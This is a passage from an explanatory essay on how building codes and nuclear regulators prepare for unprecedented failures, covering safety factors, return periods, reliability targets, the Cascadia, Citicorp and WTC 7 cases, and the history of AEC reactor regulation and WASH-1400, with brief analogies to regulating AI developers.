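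A model can also meet the condition if it has correctly predicted something people can check. If a calculation predicts how far the county's bridge sways in a moderate wind, and strain gauge readings match the prediction, a warning based on it about a severe gale deserves some weight. The warning deserves less if the gale would involve forces the calculation leaves out. Models used to argue that something is safe should meet the same standard. Thiokol's calculation of the maximum O-ring erosion from hot gas failed to meet it, because later damage went well beyond that maximum.

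Precursors show that the first steps towards a disaster have happened outside the laboratory, and sometimes how often. Their strength as evidence depends on how much more would have to happen before the disaster. A cracked hanger is strong evidence if calculations show that the neighbouring hangers can't carry its load, and much weaker evidence if those hangers can carry several times that load.

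Loose analogies and unexplained expert worry are weaker still, because people can usually find an analogy for either side, but they can still justify further research. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, with weak evidence supporting research, stronger evidence supporting telling the public, and the strongest supporting controls. For the county, general unease about light decks would justify paying for a wind-tunnel test. If the model twisted at wind speeds that the valley might see once in a century, the county should publish the result and install gauges. If the gauges then showed the real deck starting to twist in ordinary winds, the county should close the bridge in gales until engineers had stiffened it.

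## How building codes prepare for loads never yet seen

Many building code provisions followed fires and collapses, although supporters of early regulation often cite the codes as proof that the law acts before disasters. After the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament required London's new houses to have outer walls of brick or stone. In May 1968 a gas explosion brought down a corner of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in east London, and killed four people. Two years later Britain required designers of taller buildings to guard against the loss of one support bringing down much of the structure. The main American standard for structural loads had no tornado criteria until December 2021. ASCE's *Newly Updated Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria* (2021) lists the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, among the events that informed the new edition.

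Building codes require each building to be designed for loads it has not yet faced. A new office block has never stood in a severe gale, and its site may not have had one since measurements began, but the designer still has to show that the building would survive one.

### Raising the load and marking down the strength

A designer starts with a load that people can measure or estimate, such as the weight of a crowd, and multiplies it by a load factor. *BS EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of Europe's basic structural standard, recommends factors of 1.35 for people and road traffic on a bridge and 1.5 for wind. The heaviest crowd and the worst gale rarely arrive together, so a footbridge designer who treats the crowd as the main load counts only 30% of the wind. Suppose that the deck's own weight pulls on a cable with a force of 100, the crowd adds 60 and the gale adds 20. The cable must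 be able to carry

1.35 × 100 + 1.35 × 60 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 20 = 225

although the three loads together come to only 180.

The designer also has to reduce the calculated strength, because some steel is weaker than average and the formulas aren't exact. American codes multiply it by a resistance factor. For a steel beam in bending the factor is usually 0.9, so the designer may count on only 90% of the calculated strength.

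Together, these factors create a safety margin, strength beyond what the expected load requires. The margin helps against a larger crowd, a stronger gale or a poor batch of steel, so the designer doesn't have to predict which will occur.

American designers used to multiply the 50-year snow load by 1.6 everywhere, a factor derived from the average of eight locations. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?*, this required too much strength in some regions and too little in others, and the current standard uses a snow load calculated for each site.

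Wind, snow and earthquakes have no obvious maximum, so codes choose a return period, the average interval between events of a given size. An event with a return period of T years has a 1/T chance of happening in any year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^50

An earthquake with a 475-year return period has a 10% chance of occurring within 50 years, and one with a 2,475-year return period has a 2% chance. The return periods look oddly precise because the code committees chose the round percentages first. A 50-year storm has a 64% chance of occurring within 50 years, so a building that could only just withstand one would be a bad investment.

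American codes require longer return periods for buildings whose failure would do more harm. International Code Council's *Demystifying Loads for Building Officials* (2024) gives 700 years for wind on ordinary buildings and 1,700 for the next category up. The examples below follow Engineering Express' *ASCE 7 Risk Category Summary*:

| Risk category | Examples | Return period of design wind | Chance of such a wind in 50 years |
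|---|---|---|---|
| I | Storage sheds | 300 years | 15% |
| II | Houses, most businesses | 700 years | 7% |
| III | Schools, large halls | 1,700 years | 3% |
| IV | Hospitals | 3,000 years | 2% |

Because nobody has 1,700 years of wind measurements, engineers fit a curve to decades of records from many weather stations and extend it, or they simulate thousands of hurricanes. The estimate becomes less certain the further they extend the curve, and a changing climate makes old records a poorer guide.

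### What a reliability target means

A structure that meets the code can still fail if an unusually heavy load falls on an unusually weak part. Engineers express this risk with the reliability index, β, which is the average gap between strength and load divided by the standard deviation of that gap.

Suppose a beam's strength averages 340 with a standard deviation of 30, and the heaviest load in 50 years averages 150 with a standard deviation of 40. The average gap between strength and load is 190. If the two are independent, the gap's standard deviation is √(30² + 40²), or 50, so β is 190/50, or 3.8. If both also follow bell curves, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about 7 in 100,000.

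The Eurocodes, Europe's common design standards, set a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings. *The target reliability of the eurocodes* gives the one-year equivalent as 4.7, or about a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and criticizes the codes for not specifying which period to use. The American target for ordinary buildings is an index of 3.0, which STRUCTURE magazine equates to a 3 in 100,000 chance of failure per year. Over 50 years that is about 20 times the European probability, although the American figure is for parts that bend before they break and so give some warning.

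*BS EN 1990* also lets each European country change the recommended factors to aim for a different level of reliability. Small changes in the reliability index make a large difference to the probability of failure. An index of 3 corresponds to about one in 740, and an index of 6 to about one in a billion. The second figure would be meaningless as a forecast, because a serious mistake by the designer or builder is far more likely.

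The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of engineers, bases its targets on the harm a failure would do and the cost of preventing it. JCSS's *Target Reliability* proposes these yearly limits on the chance of failure:

| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor harm (silos, masts) | Moderate harm (offices, flats) | Large harm (hospitals, high-rises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
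| Normal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Low | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Earthquakes usually belong in the row for expensive safety measures, because their force is so uncertain that high reliability would cost too much. ideCAD, a maker of structural design software, gives the American earthquake target as a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years. That is about 140 times the Eurocodes' 7 in 100,000, so people who cite building codes as a model of extreme caution should specify the hazard.

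These targets come from calculations rather than counts of collapses. By the rule of three, engineers would need to watch more than 40,000 similar buildings for 50 years without a failure to show that the probability of failure was below 7 in 100,000. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that structural engineers also get little feedback, because they rarely learn the actual stresses in a finished building. The committee supports its targets partly by comparing them with earlier practice and statistics, so the rules also draw on a long record of buildings that stood.

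The targets also apply to structures as designed, not as built, and don't account for human error or ignorance. If a contractor substitutes a weaker connection and the beam's average strength falls from 340 to 240, the reliability index falls to 1.8 and the chance of failure rises to 3.6%, about 500 times the target. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur warned that too much attention to safety factors hides the real risk, because gross errors in design or construction are the greatest danger to the public.

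Plan review and inspection are supposed to catch those errors. Structural engineers in Hillsboro, Oregon, for example, check the plans of proposed commercial buildings against the earthquake rules, according to the city's *Emergency Preparedness*. Without such checks, a strict code may change little. Oregon's first statewide code, adopted in 1974, covered earthquakes, but officials didn't ask for engineered designs for ordinary houses, and commercial buildings were often designed without an engineer or architect.

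### An earthquake that only trees had recorded

Oregon and Washington lie beside the Cascadia subduction zone, a 600-mile boundary where one of the Pacific's plates slides beneath North America. No instrument has recorded a great earthquake there. According to Temblor, researchers realised in the 1980s that the zone's quiet could be a sign of danger. Until then, some scientists had taken it to mean that the plates might be slipping past each other harmlessly.

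The region's written records cover little more than 200 years, so the absence of a great earthquake in them was weak evidence of safety. If great earthquakes come every 500 years on average, about two-thirds of 200-year periods will contain none.

The best early evidence came from dead trees. Butler (2014) describes "drowned forests" along the coast, including one on the Copalis River in Washington. The coast rises slowly while the plates are locked together, then drops within minutes when they slip, and the tide floods the forest. Part of the Japanese coast dropped below sea level in the same way in March 2011. Geologists also found sheets of sand that a tsunami could have left on top of the buried soil.

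Tree rings later showed that the trees had died between the growing seasons of 1699 and 1700. Japanese officials had recorded a tsunami in January 1700 but had felt no earthquake before it. In 1996 researchers worked backwards from the tsunami's arrival time and concluded that the Cascadia fault had slipped at about 9 pm on 26 January.

Layers of mud from underwater landslides extend the record to about 10,000 years. By 2017 the time since the last great earthquake was longer than three-quarters of the gaps between earthquakes in that record, according to Multnomah County's *Cascadia Subduction Zone Earthquake*. Claims Journal's *Oregon Wrestles With Building Facilities in Tsunami Zones* (2020) put the chance of a Cascadia earthquake off Oregon in the next 50 years at 37%. Estimates for an earthquake as large as the one in 1700 are lower.

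Oregon raised its requirements in steps. The usual measure is base shear, the sideways force that a building must resist at its base. Oregon Building Codes Division (2012) gives figures for a typical wood-framed building:

| Year | Change | Base shear, as a share of the building's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | First statewide code, with all of Oregon in Zone 2 (moderate damage) | 5.0% |
| 1990 | Most of the state moves to Zone 2B | 6.9% |
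| 1993 | Counties west of the Cascade mountains move to Zone 3 | 10.3% |
| 1998 | New formula, and the southern coast moves to Zone 4 | 16.4% in Zone 3 |
| 2004 | A 2,500-year earthquake replaces a 500-year one | 11.3% |

The design force fell in 2004, even though the code had switched to a rarer earthquake, because the new method used the ground conditions at each site and only two-thirds of that earthquake's shaking. The force was still more than twice the 1974 figure.

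Cascadia wasn't the only reason for the changes. The Division's history credits federal earthquake research for the 1998 revision but doesn't name the fault. Oregon's geology agency says earthquakes were first recognized as a major hazard in the late 1980s, because of research on Cascadia and on smaller local faults. Earthquakes of magnitude 5.6 to 6.0 also struck Oregon in March and September 1993, and probably made later changes easier to pass. But the first increase came before them, and a magnitude 9 earthquake releases more than 30,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 6, so engineers couldn't have learned how to prepare for one from the 1993 earthquakes.

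The new rules did not cover most of the region's existing buildings. Pro Builder's *Research indicates major earthquake looming Pacific Northwest* quotes The New Yorker's finding that few places there had a code suited to a magnitude 9 earthquake until 1994, and that the vast majority of buildings were older. Rules for new houses also lagged. In 1990, Oregon's separate code for one- and two-family homes still put nearly the whole state in Zone 1, and the only bracing it required was a board set into the wall every 25 feet. A code for new construction has its full effect only after people replace or strengthen the older buildings, which can take most of a century.

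The standard is also lower than many people assume, because it aims to keep people alive, not to keep the building usable. OPB (2025) reported that campaigners asked the legislature that year to require new schools that people could occupy straight after an earthquake, and that school associations resisted. After the legislature took up tsunami risk in 1995, Oregon restricted new schools, hospitals and fire stations in the flood zone. Building Design + Construction's *Oregon rescinds tsunami zone construction ban* reports that the state withdrew the ban in 2019 after coastal officials complained that it could stifle development. Chris Goldfinger, a geologist who studies the fault, objected in Claims Journal that a hospital built to the tsunami standard might keep its steel skeleton while everyone inside died.

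No great earthquake has yet tested Oregon's newer buildings, so nobody knows how well the rules will work. The Cascadia case shows that a government can act on a disaster missing from every written record in the region. But trees there preserved evidence of earlier earthquakes, so the case doesn't show that a government can foresee a disaster that has never happened.

### A skyscraper repaired before it failed

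A new type of structure has no record of past failures. The 59-storey Citicorp tower in New York, which opened in 1977, stands on 114-foot columns at the middle of each side instead of the corners, because a church occupied one corner of the site. Large diagonal braces carry the wind load to these columns. The design specified welded joints in the braces, but the builders used bolts, which were cheaper.

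New York's code required engineers to consider only wind blowing straight at a face of the building. In 1978, questions from students led William LeMessurier, the chief structural engineer, to examine winds that strike a corner. One student, Diane Hartley, had calculated that these caused 42% more stress, according to AccuWeather. Simple geometry gives a similar figure, since a diagonal force splits into two parts, each 71% as large, and a brace that carries both in full bears 141% of the original force.

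ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025) reports that LeMessurier concluded the bolted tower had a one in 50 chance of toppling each year. If a power cut stopped the heavy damper that reduced the tower's sway, the chance would rise to one in 16. A building with that yearly risk has a 96% chance of collapsing within 50 years, but because it also has a 94% chance of getting through its first year, the tower's clean record was worthless as evidence that it was safe.

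Welders strengthened the joints at night and tenants kept using the offices during the day, while the city prepared an evacuation plan. On 1 September Hurricane Ella approached before the work was finished, then turned away. The repairs ended that year, and the public didn't learn about them until 1995.

Later research suggests that the danger may not have existed, although engineers often teach the story as a disaster averted. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (2019), by Park, Duthinh and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled a similar tower using modern wind-tunnel data. Corner winds put 20 to 30% less force on the legs than face winds did, and they also put less stress on the braces. The researchers did not have complete blueprints, and their data were for a building standing alone in open country.

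Surrounding buildings could have changed the result, so Duthinh went back to the original 1975 tests, which had included them, in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads*. LeMessurier had said in a lecture that face winds produced the larger overturning force in those tests. Duthinh thinks LeMessurier added the full effects of wind on two faces, as if both peaked at the same instant, which would double the stress in some braces. Computers in 1978 couldn't calculate how the loads changed from moment to moment.

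Duthinh also cites the current American standard, which combines the two loads at 75% of their separate values. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because a brace that took both loads in full would still carry 150% of one load under that rule. According to NIST's *Blown Away*, the simulation suggests that a tower safe against face winds would also have been safe against corner winds, whether bolted or welded. This does not settle whether the bolted tower was safe against face winds, and the researchers have called for a fresh look at the case.

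Repairing the tower was probably still right given what LeMessurier knew. If the estimate of one in 50 a year was 100 times too high, the risk would be one in 5,000 a year, twice what the Joint Committee accepts for tall buildings even when safety is expensive. The welding was also a small expense compared with the loss of an occupied skyscraper in Manhattan.

Neither design review nor inspection brought the switch to bolts at Citicorp to LeMessurier's attention. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It* asks why, and compares the case to the 1981 walkway collapse at the Kansas City Hyatt Regency, which killed 114 people after a change to the steel drawings had not been properly reviewed. The warning about Citicorp came from students who had no part in the project.

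### A collapse with no precedent

World Trade Center 7 was a 47-storey office building beside the twin towers. On 11 September 2001 debris from the north tower set it on fire, and it fell nearly seven hours later. NIST called this the first known total collapse of a tall building caused mainly by fire. About 4,000 people had already left, and nobody died in the building.

The fires were ordinary ones, fed by desks, paper and carpet. Similar fires had burned in tall buildings in New York in 1970, Los Angeles in 1988 and Philadelphia in 1991, and none of those buildings collapsed. Someone could reasonably have concluded from those cases that office fires don't destroy skyscrapers, although the three buildings had different structures from this one.

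NIST reconstructed the collapse from photographs, video and computer simulation, because contractors had disposed of the steel before the investigation began. Heat made the long floor beams expand, and a girder on floor 13 came loose from column 79. That floor fell and broke the floors below it, which left the column without sideways support over nine storeys. The column buckled even though it had stayed below 200°C, cool enough to keep nearly all its strength. The failure then spread through the whole building.

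Expansion caused this damage at temperatures hundreds of degrees below those normally used to set fire ratings. The standard fire test heats columns, girders and sections of floor separately, so it can't show how an expanding beam pushes on the rest of a frame. No one was responsible for checking this either. Architects chose fireproofing from a catalogue of test results, and structural engineers didn't have to treat fire as a load. The building generally complied with the city's code.

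Sprinklers would probably have prevented the collapse, but on the lower 20 floors they depended on the city's water main, which the falling towers had broken. A backup tank for those floors would have helped in many kinds of emergency, whether or not anyone had foreseen this one.

Testing what happens when one support fails might also have exposed the weakness. When NIST removed a section of column 79 from its computer model, with no fire or debris damage, the whole modeled building still collapsed. British rules introduced after the Ronan Point collapse already required designers to consider the loss of a support. Designers could either show that the damage would stay local or make the support exceptionally strong, and neither option required them to guess what might destroy it.

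In February 2008, American code officials were considering a proposal to guard against spreading collapse, which NIST (2008) said was based on provisions that had been in British codes "for a generation". That September, they approved 23 changes that drew on NIST's work on the unprecedented World Trade Center collapse, including wider stairs and better fireproofing. They did not approve nine other proposals, including a requirement to design against spreading collapse, which addressed the collapsed building's main structural weakness. They approved another 17 changes in 2010.

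Fire has since destroyed another tall building, the 16-storey Plasco Building in Tehran. It collapsed completely in January 2017, killing 22 people, 16 of them firefighters (Ahmadi, Aghakouchak and colleagues, 2019, *Collapse of the 16-Story Plasco Building in Tehran due to Fire*).

### Why the method works for most buildings

Engineers can prepare an ordinary building for a load it has never carried because they know the physics. They can load sample beams in a laboratory until the beams break, and check whether their formulas predict the breaking point. The same formulas apply to a beam that will carry only a fraction of that force in normal use.

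They can also measure the loads. People can weigh lorries and snow, and record the wind at thousands of weather stations. Even the Cascadia earthquakes left traces that geologists could date. An AI developer has no agreed measure of load or strength from which to calculate a margin.

Most buildings resemble many others. If the safety factors for steel frames were far too low, ordinary storms would soon damage some of the thousands in use, and engineers could correct the rules before a severe storm tested the rest. Citicorp's combination of columns and bolted braces was unusual, so engineers could learn less from other buildings. World Trade Center 7 had a common type of frame, but no building like it was known to have burned for hours without sprinklers.

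The Joint Committee's table does not cover the most destructive failures. The committee recommends a full cost-benefit analysis when the combined cost of construction and failure would be more than ten times the cost of construction alone, and the absolute loss would also be large. It adds that the analysis may show that the structure should not be built.

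## How nuclear regulators plan for accidents that have not happened

The engineers who built the first nuclear reactors lacked most of the advantages that make building codes work. There were few reactors, the designs varied, and a single failure might have harmed a whole city. In 1950 the US government's Reactor Safeguards Committee, a panel of experts led by the physicist Edward Teller, feared that the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state could run out of control. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the committee would have stopped worrying if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was only one in a million. Nobody could show this. By the rule of three, it would have taken three million reactor-years without a disaster, and Hanford had only a few reactors, the oldest dating from 1944.

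The committee relied on distance instead. It wanted an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles of

0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

For a Hanford reactor of 250 megawatts, this gives an empty zone with a radius of five miles. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) shows that such zones extended beyond Hanford's borders, although the site was large and isolated. A commercial plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need 17 empty miles in every direction, which would put it far from most of its customers.

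General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to calculate the odds of a reactor disaster in 1953. Its head of statistics proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the chance of each one, and combining them. The company gave up on realistic figures after eight months. Its staff struggled to imagine all the ways a reactor might fail, and its statisticians and engineers didn't understand each other's fields.

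In their 1955 paper *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, McCullough, Mills and Teller noted that no runaway reactor had yet killed anyone, but they called this luck and said nobody could count on it continuing. Until much safer machines became available, they wanted operators to keep "the same caution after ten years of safe running" as on the first day. Chalmers, by contrast, had treated the record of British liners as proof of safety.

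### The worst accident that seemed credible

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated American nuclear power until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced it. The AEC couldn't say how likely a disaster was, so it made designers plan for the worst accident that experts considered realistic, called the maximum credible accident. The AEC later replaced this with a list of design basis accidents, which a company must show its plant can withstand to get a licence. Bartel's examples include a major break in the cooling system, the sudden ejection of a control rod, and the failure of a main cooling pump. A meteor strike is possible, but the AEC did not consider it credible, so designers could ignore it.

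Conservative assumptions take the place of missing data. For each accident on the list, the designer assumes unfavourable conditions, such as a pipe that breaks clean through instead of cracking. The AEC also used conservative assumptions for the small amounts of radioactivity that plants release in normal operation, calculating the dose to an imaginary person who stood outdoors at the edge of the site all day, every day of the year.

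Under the single-failure criterion, a safety system must still work if any one of its components fails. A plant that needs one emergency pump must therefore have at least two. Like the British rule about losing one support of a tall building, the criterion doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of the failure, but it doesn't cover two components that fail together.

Defence in depth means using several successive barriers so that no single failure leads to disaster. In a typical American plant, the uranium fuel sits inside sealed metal tubes. The tubes stand in a steel vessel full of water, which carries away their heat. A containment building surrounds the vessel and its pipes.

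### A broken pipe, followed through the barriers

In a loss-of-coolant accident, the water that cools the fuel escapes. An applicant's analysis of a large break goes roughly like this:

1. A main pipe breaks. Hot water under high pressure turns to steam and rushes into the containment building. The applicant also assumes that the plant loses its outside electricity supply.
2. Control rods enter the core and the chain reaction stops. The fuel still produces heat, because the radioactive material in it keeps decaying. McCullough and colleagues gave figures for a reactor running at 250 megawatts, which would still produce about 2.7 megawatts nearly three hours after shutdown. A reactor 12 times as powerful would produce more than 30, enough to melt its fuel if no water reached it.
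3. Diesel generators start, and emergency pumps push water into the core. The applicant assumes that one generator fails and that its pump therefore doesn't run. A second generator and pump have to be able to do the job alone.
4. The fuel tubes heat up before the water covers them again. Under a rule that the AEC adopted in 1973, the applicant must show that they stay below 2,200°F, well short of their melting point.
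5. Some tubes may burst anyway and release radioactive gas. The containment building holds most of it, while sprays of cold water condense the steam and bring down the pressure.
6. A little gas leaks out. To test the building and the site, the applicant assumes that the fuel has released far more radioactive material than steps 1 to 5 would lead anyone to expect, and calculates the dose to people nearby.

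An important part of defence in depth is that the applicant must design the containment building without assuming that the emergency pumps have worked. If the applicant did assume this, the building would need to hold very little radioactive material, and it could be too weak to contain the release if the pumps failed.

### Who had to prove what

A company that wanted to build a reactor had to make the case that it would be safe. The NRC's short history of nuclear regulation describes a two-step process under a 1954 law. The company first submitted a safety analysis, and received a construction permit if the AEC found "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public. Before loading fuel, the company had to show that the finished plant met all the safety requirements. AEC staff and the committee of outside experts, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor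 Safeguards, reviewed each application.

Russell had this kind of rule in mind when he compared AI companies with reactor operators. But the standard of proof was expert opinion. McCullough, who chaired the advisory committee, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

The AEC was also supposed to promote nuclear power, which could influence its judgment. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC issued the permit anyway, by three votes to one, on condition that the applicants resolved the doubts before starting the reactor. One commissioner explained that waiting for the answers might delay a very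 important programme. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, three years after it started up. In practice, the two-step process weakened the burden of proof, because a regulator finds it much harder to refuse a finished plant than one that is still only planned.

The industry didn't rely on its clean record either when its own money was at stake. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, and a General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that the company would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more. Congress added $500 million that year. An AEC study, WASH-740, had just estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, so the combined cover would have paid for only 8% of it.

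The AEC asked experts how likely such an accident was. Some refused to give a number because they thought nobody could know. The rest gave estimates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per year of reactor operation, according to Behr (2021) in *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate*.

### Reactors outgrow their containment buildings

In the 1960s utilities began to order much larger reactors. The ones already running produced 200 megawatts of electricity or less, while many of the new ones would produce 800 to 1,100. This was a much bigger increase in size than that of the *Olympic*, which was only about 50 percent larger than earlier liners. Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued construction permits for 38 reactors larger than the 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, which didn't start up until 1969.

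A larger core produces more heat after shutdown, but manufacturers hadn't enlarged the containment buildings to match. In 1966 the advisory committee realised that if the emergency cooling failed in one of the larger plants, the molten fuel might melt through the steel vessel and then through the concrete floor. Engineers called this the China syndrome, after a joke that the fuel would keep sinking until it reached China. Steam or chemical explosions might also break the containment building open.

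Until then, the AEC had regarded containment as an independent last barrier. Now a failure of the emergency cooling alone could lead to the loss of both the core and the containment building. Some advisers wanted stronger containment and more varied safety systems, while General Electric wanted to make the emergency cooling so reliable that nobody would need to plan for a meltdown. An AEC task force largely agreed with the company in 1967, although one AEC official objected that General Electric was ignoring the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective".

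The AEC changed its draft design rules in 1967. The 1965 version had required containment to survive even if emergency cooling failed completely, but the 1967 version required only a "substantial margin" for such a failure. In return, the AEC extended the single-failure criterion to electric power and to the systems that cool the core and the containment. The official objection was strong, because the change replaced a separate barrier with more equipment of the same kind, which nobody had tested at full size.

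In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model reactor core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor. They let its water escape through a break and then pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of that water flowed out through the break. The model differed from a real reactor in more than size, so the test couldn't show that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations that companies were using to show that their plants were safe.

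The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, and in June 1971 it issued temporary rules that forced some plants to run at lower power. Critics called for a halt to licensing. Public hearings on emergency cooling began in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. They produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and some of the AEC's own experts disagreed with its position. The final rule made small but important changes to the temporary rules.

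Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought that the China syndrome had changed the whole argument for reactor safety. While engineers trusted containment, they could say that even the worst accident would do no harm outside the plant. Once they lost that trust, they had to argue that a disaster was possible but very unlikely, which meant estimating its probability.

### Estimating an accident from its parts

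Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of a major accident had gone badly. In the mid-1960s the AEC commissioned two estimates for an update of WASH-740. One, based on the short operating record, showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. The other, based on judgment and some failure data, put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion. The first figure is at least 200,000 times the second. The AEC published neither the estimates nor the update, which found that larger reactors could cause a much worse disaster, with perhaps 45,000 deaths.

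Under pressure from Congress and environmental groups, the AEC tried again in 1972. It hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how likely accidents were and how much harm they would do. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study involved nearly 60 people and cost several million dollars. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA estimates the chance of a disaster by combining the failure probabilities of the steps that lead to it.

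Before any large commercial reactor had melted down, analysts could estimate the risk from failures of individual parts, which were much more common. For example, if 50 similar pumps each start once a month, they provide 600 trials a year, and six failures suggest a failure rate of about one in 100. An analyst can collect such figures for pumps, valves and generators, then calculate how often parts whose combined failure could cause a meltdown will fail at the same time.

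The calculation uses two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to its causes. Suppose that a plant has two emergency cooling lines, each of which can protect the core by itself. A line fails if its pump doesn't start (a 0.6% chance) or its valve sticks (0.4%), so its total chance of failure is about 1%. The system fails only if both lines fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is

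0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards, with a branch wherever a safety system either works or fails. Suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that containment fails in one meltdown out of ten. The tree then has three possible endings:

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Result |
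|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not tested | 0.001 × 0.9999 | About 1 in 1,000 | Core survives |
| Fails | Holds | 0.001 × 0.0001 × 0.9 | 9 in 100 million | Core melts, little escapes |
| Fails | Fails | 0.001 × 0.0001 × 0.1 | 1 in 100 million | Core melts, large release |

Adding the last two rows gives a core damage frequency of one per 10 million reactor-years from this type of accident. A real PRA repeats the process for smaller breaks, power cuts and many other starting events, and adds up the results.

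Some numbers in the tree are more reliable than others. Operators can test pumps hundreds of times, but nobody could test a containment building with a molten core, so analysts have to estimate the building's chance of failing from calculation and judgment. They also effectively assign zero probability to any accident they fail to think of, which was one of the problems General Electric had met in 1953.

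### One cause, several failures

The example assumed that the two cooling lines fail independently. Bartel describes two pumps that fail because workers maintained both incorrectly. A common cause like this can make the true risk much higher than the calculated risk.

Suppose that each line still has a 1% chance of failing, but that a tenth of that chance comes from causes that disable both lines at once. The chance that both fail is now

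0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = about 0.0011

This is 11 times the earlier figure, and it raises the core damage frequency from one in 10 million to about one in a million. Adding a third identical line would cut the chance of failure by a factor of 100 if the lines failed independently, but only from 0.00108 to 0.00100 if the common cause disables all three. A different kind of pump, with different power and maintenance, would help much more than a third identical line.

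A common cause can also make different barriers fail together. If an earthquake strong enough to break the pipe, disable the pumps and crack the containment occurred once in 100,000 years, it would cause large releases at 1,000 times the rate calculated from the tree.

Engineers had already argued about this problem when considering emergency shutdowns. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, estimated that the control rods failed to stop a reactor about once in 1,000 attempts. A plant typically needs an emergency shutdown every year, so with 1,000 reactors such a failure could happen annually. General Electric put the chance of this kind of accident at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure Hanauer called "nonsense".

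Such a figure is easy to reach on paper, since multiplying five independent chances of one in 1,000 gives one in 1,000 trillion. Epler's estimate included common causes such as electrical fires and manufacturing defects, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Other American, Canadian and British experts gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000, so Epler's was about in the middle.

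In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the seal around some cables. Cables for supposedly separate safety systems ran close together. According to a timeline published by the NRC, the fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the individual pumps would have missed this risk.

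### What the study found, and what its reviewers thought

The AEC had expected the study to be reassuring. In May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. The draft published in August 1974 put the chance of any meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, or about one meltdown every 17 years with 1,000 reactors. The study also found that most meltdowns would do much less harm than WASH-740 had suggested, because containment would usually limit the release.

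Designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but most of the risk turned out to come from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. General Electric had warned in the 1960s that the design basis accidents overlooked small mishaps that could become serious. This finding is probably the best argument for PRA, because experts who choose a few dramatic accidents by judgment may miss more ordinary ones. The finding is also more believable because the AEC had hoped for a different answer.

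The study's summary was much less careful than its analysis. It compared the risk of reactor accidents with the risks of air crashes and hurricanes, as if analysts knew them all equally well. After complaints from Morris Udall, a member of Congress, the NRC asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Their report, in September 1978, praised its methods and said that it had made the study of reactor safety more rational. As Bartel recounts, they also had serious criticisms:

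- The study understated its own uncertainties, and the summary claimed more than the analysis could support.
- It covered only two reactors in detail, and only accidents that began at full power.
- It didn't deal adequately with earthquakes, fires and human error.
- It used a doubtful model of how the weather would spread radioactive material, and was too optimistic about evacuation.

The study's most serious fault was probably that it underestimated uncertainty. If an estimate of one in 17,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true figure could be anywhere from one in 1,700 to one in 170,000. Such a study can still show which weaknesses matter most, since many errors affect all the accidents being compared, but it can't reliably measure how safe reactors are. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary and warned against using the absolute figures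 uncritically. Two months later a small leak led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's panel, said in 2015 that the study missed no important sequence of events and got the frequencies more or less right. His assessment seems generous, given what the panel wrote about fires and earthquakes.

### How safe is safe enough

A PRA can estimate a risk, but people still have to decide whether to accept it. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a limit on how likely an accident could be, based on how much radioactive iodine it would release. He thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so an accident that released ten times as much iodine had to be less than a tenth as likely.

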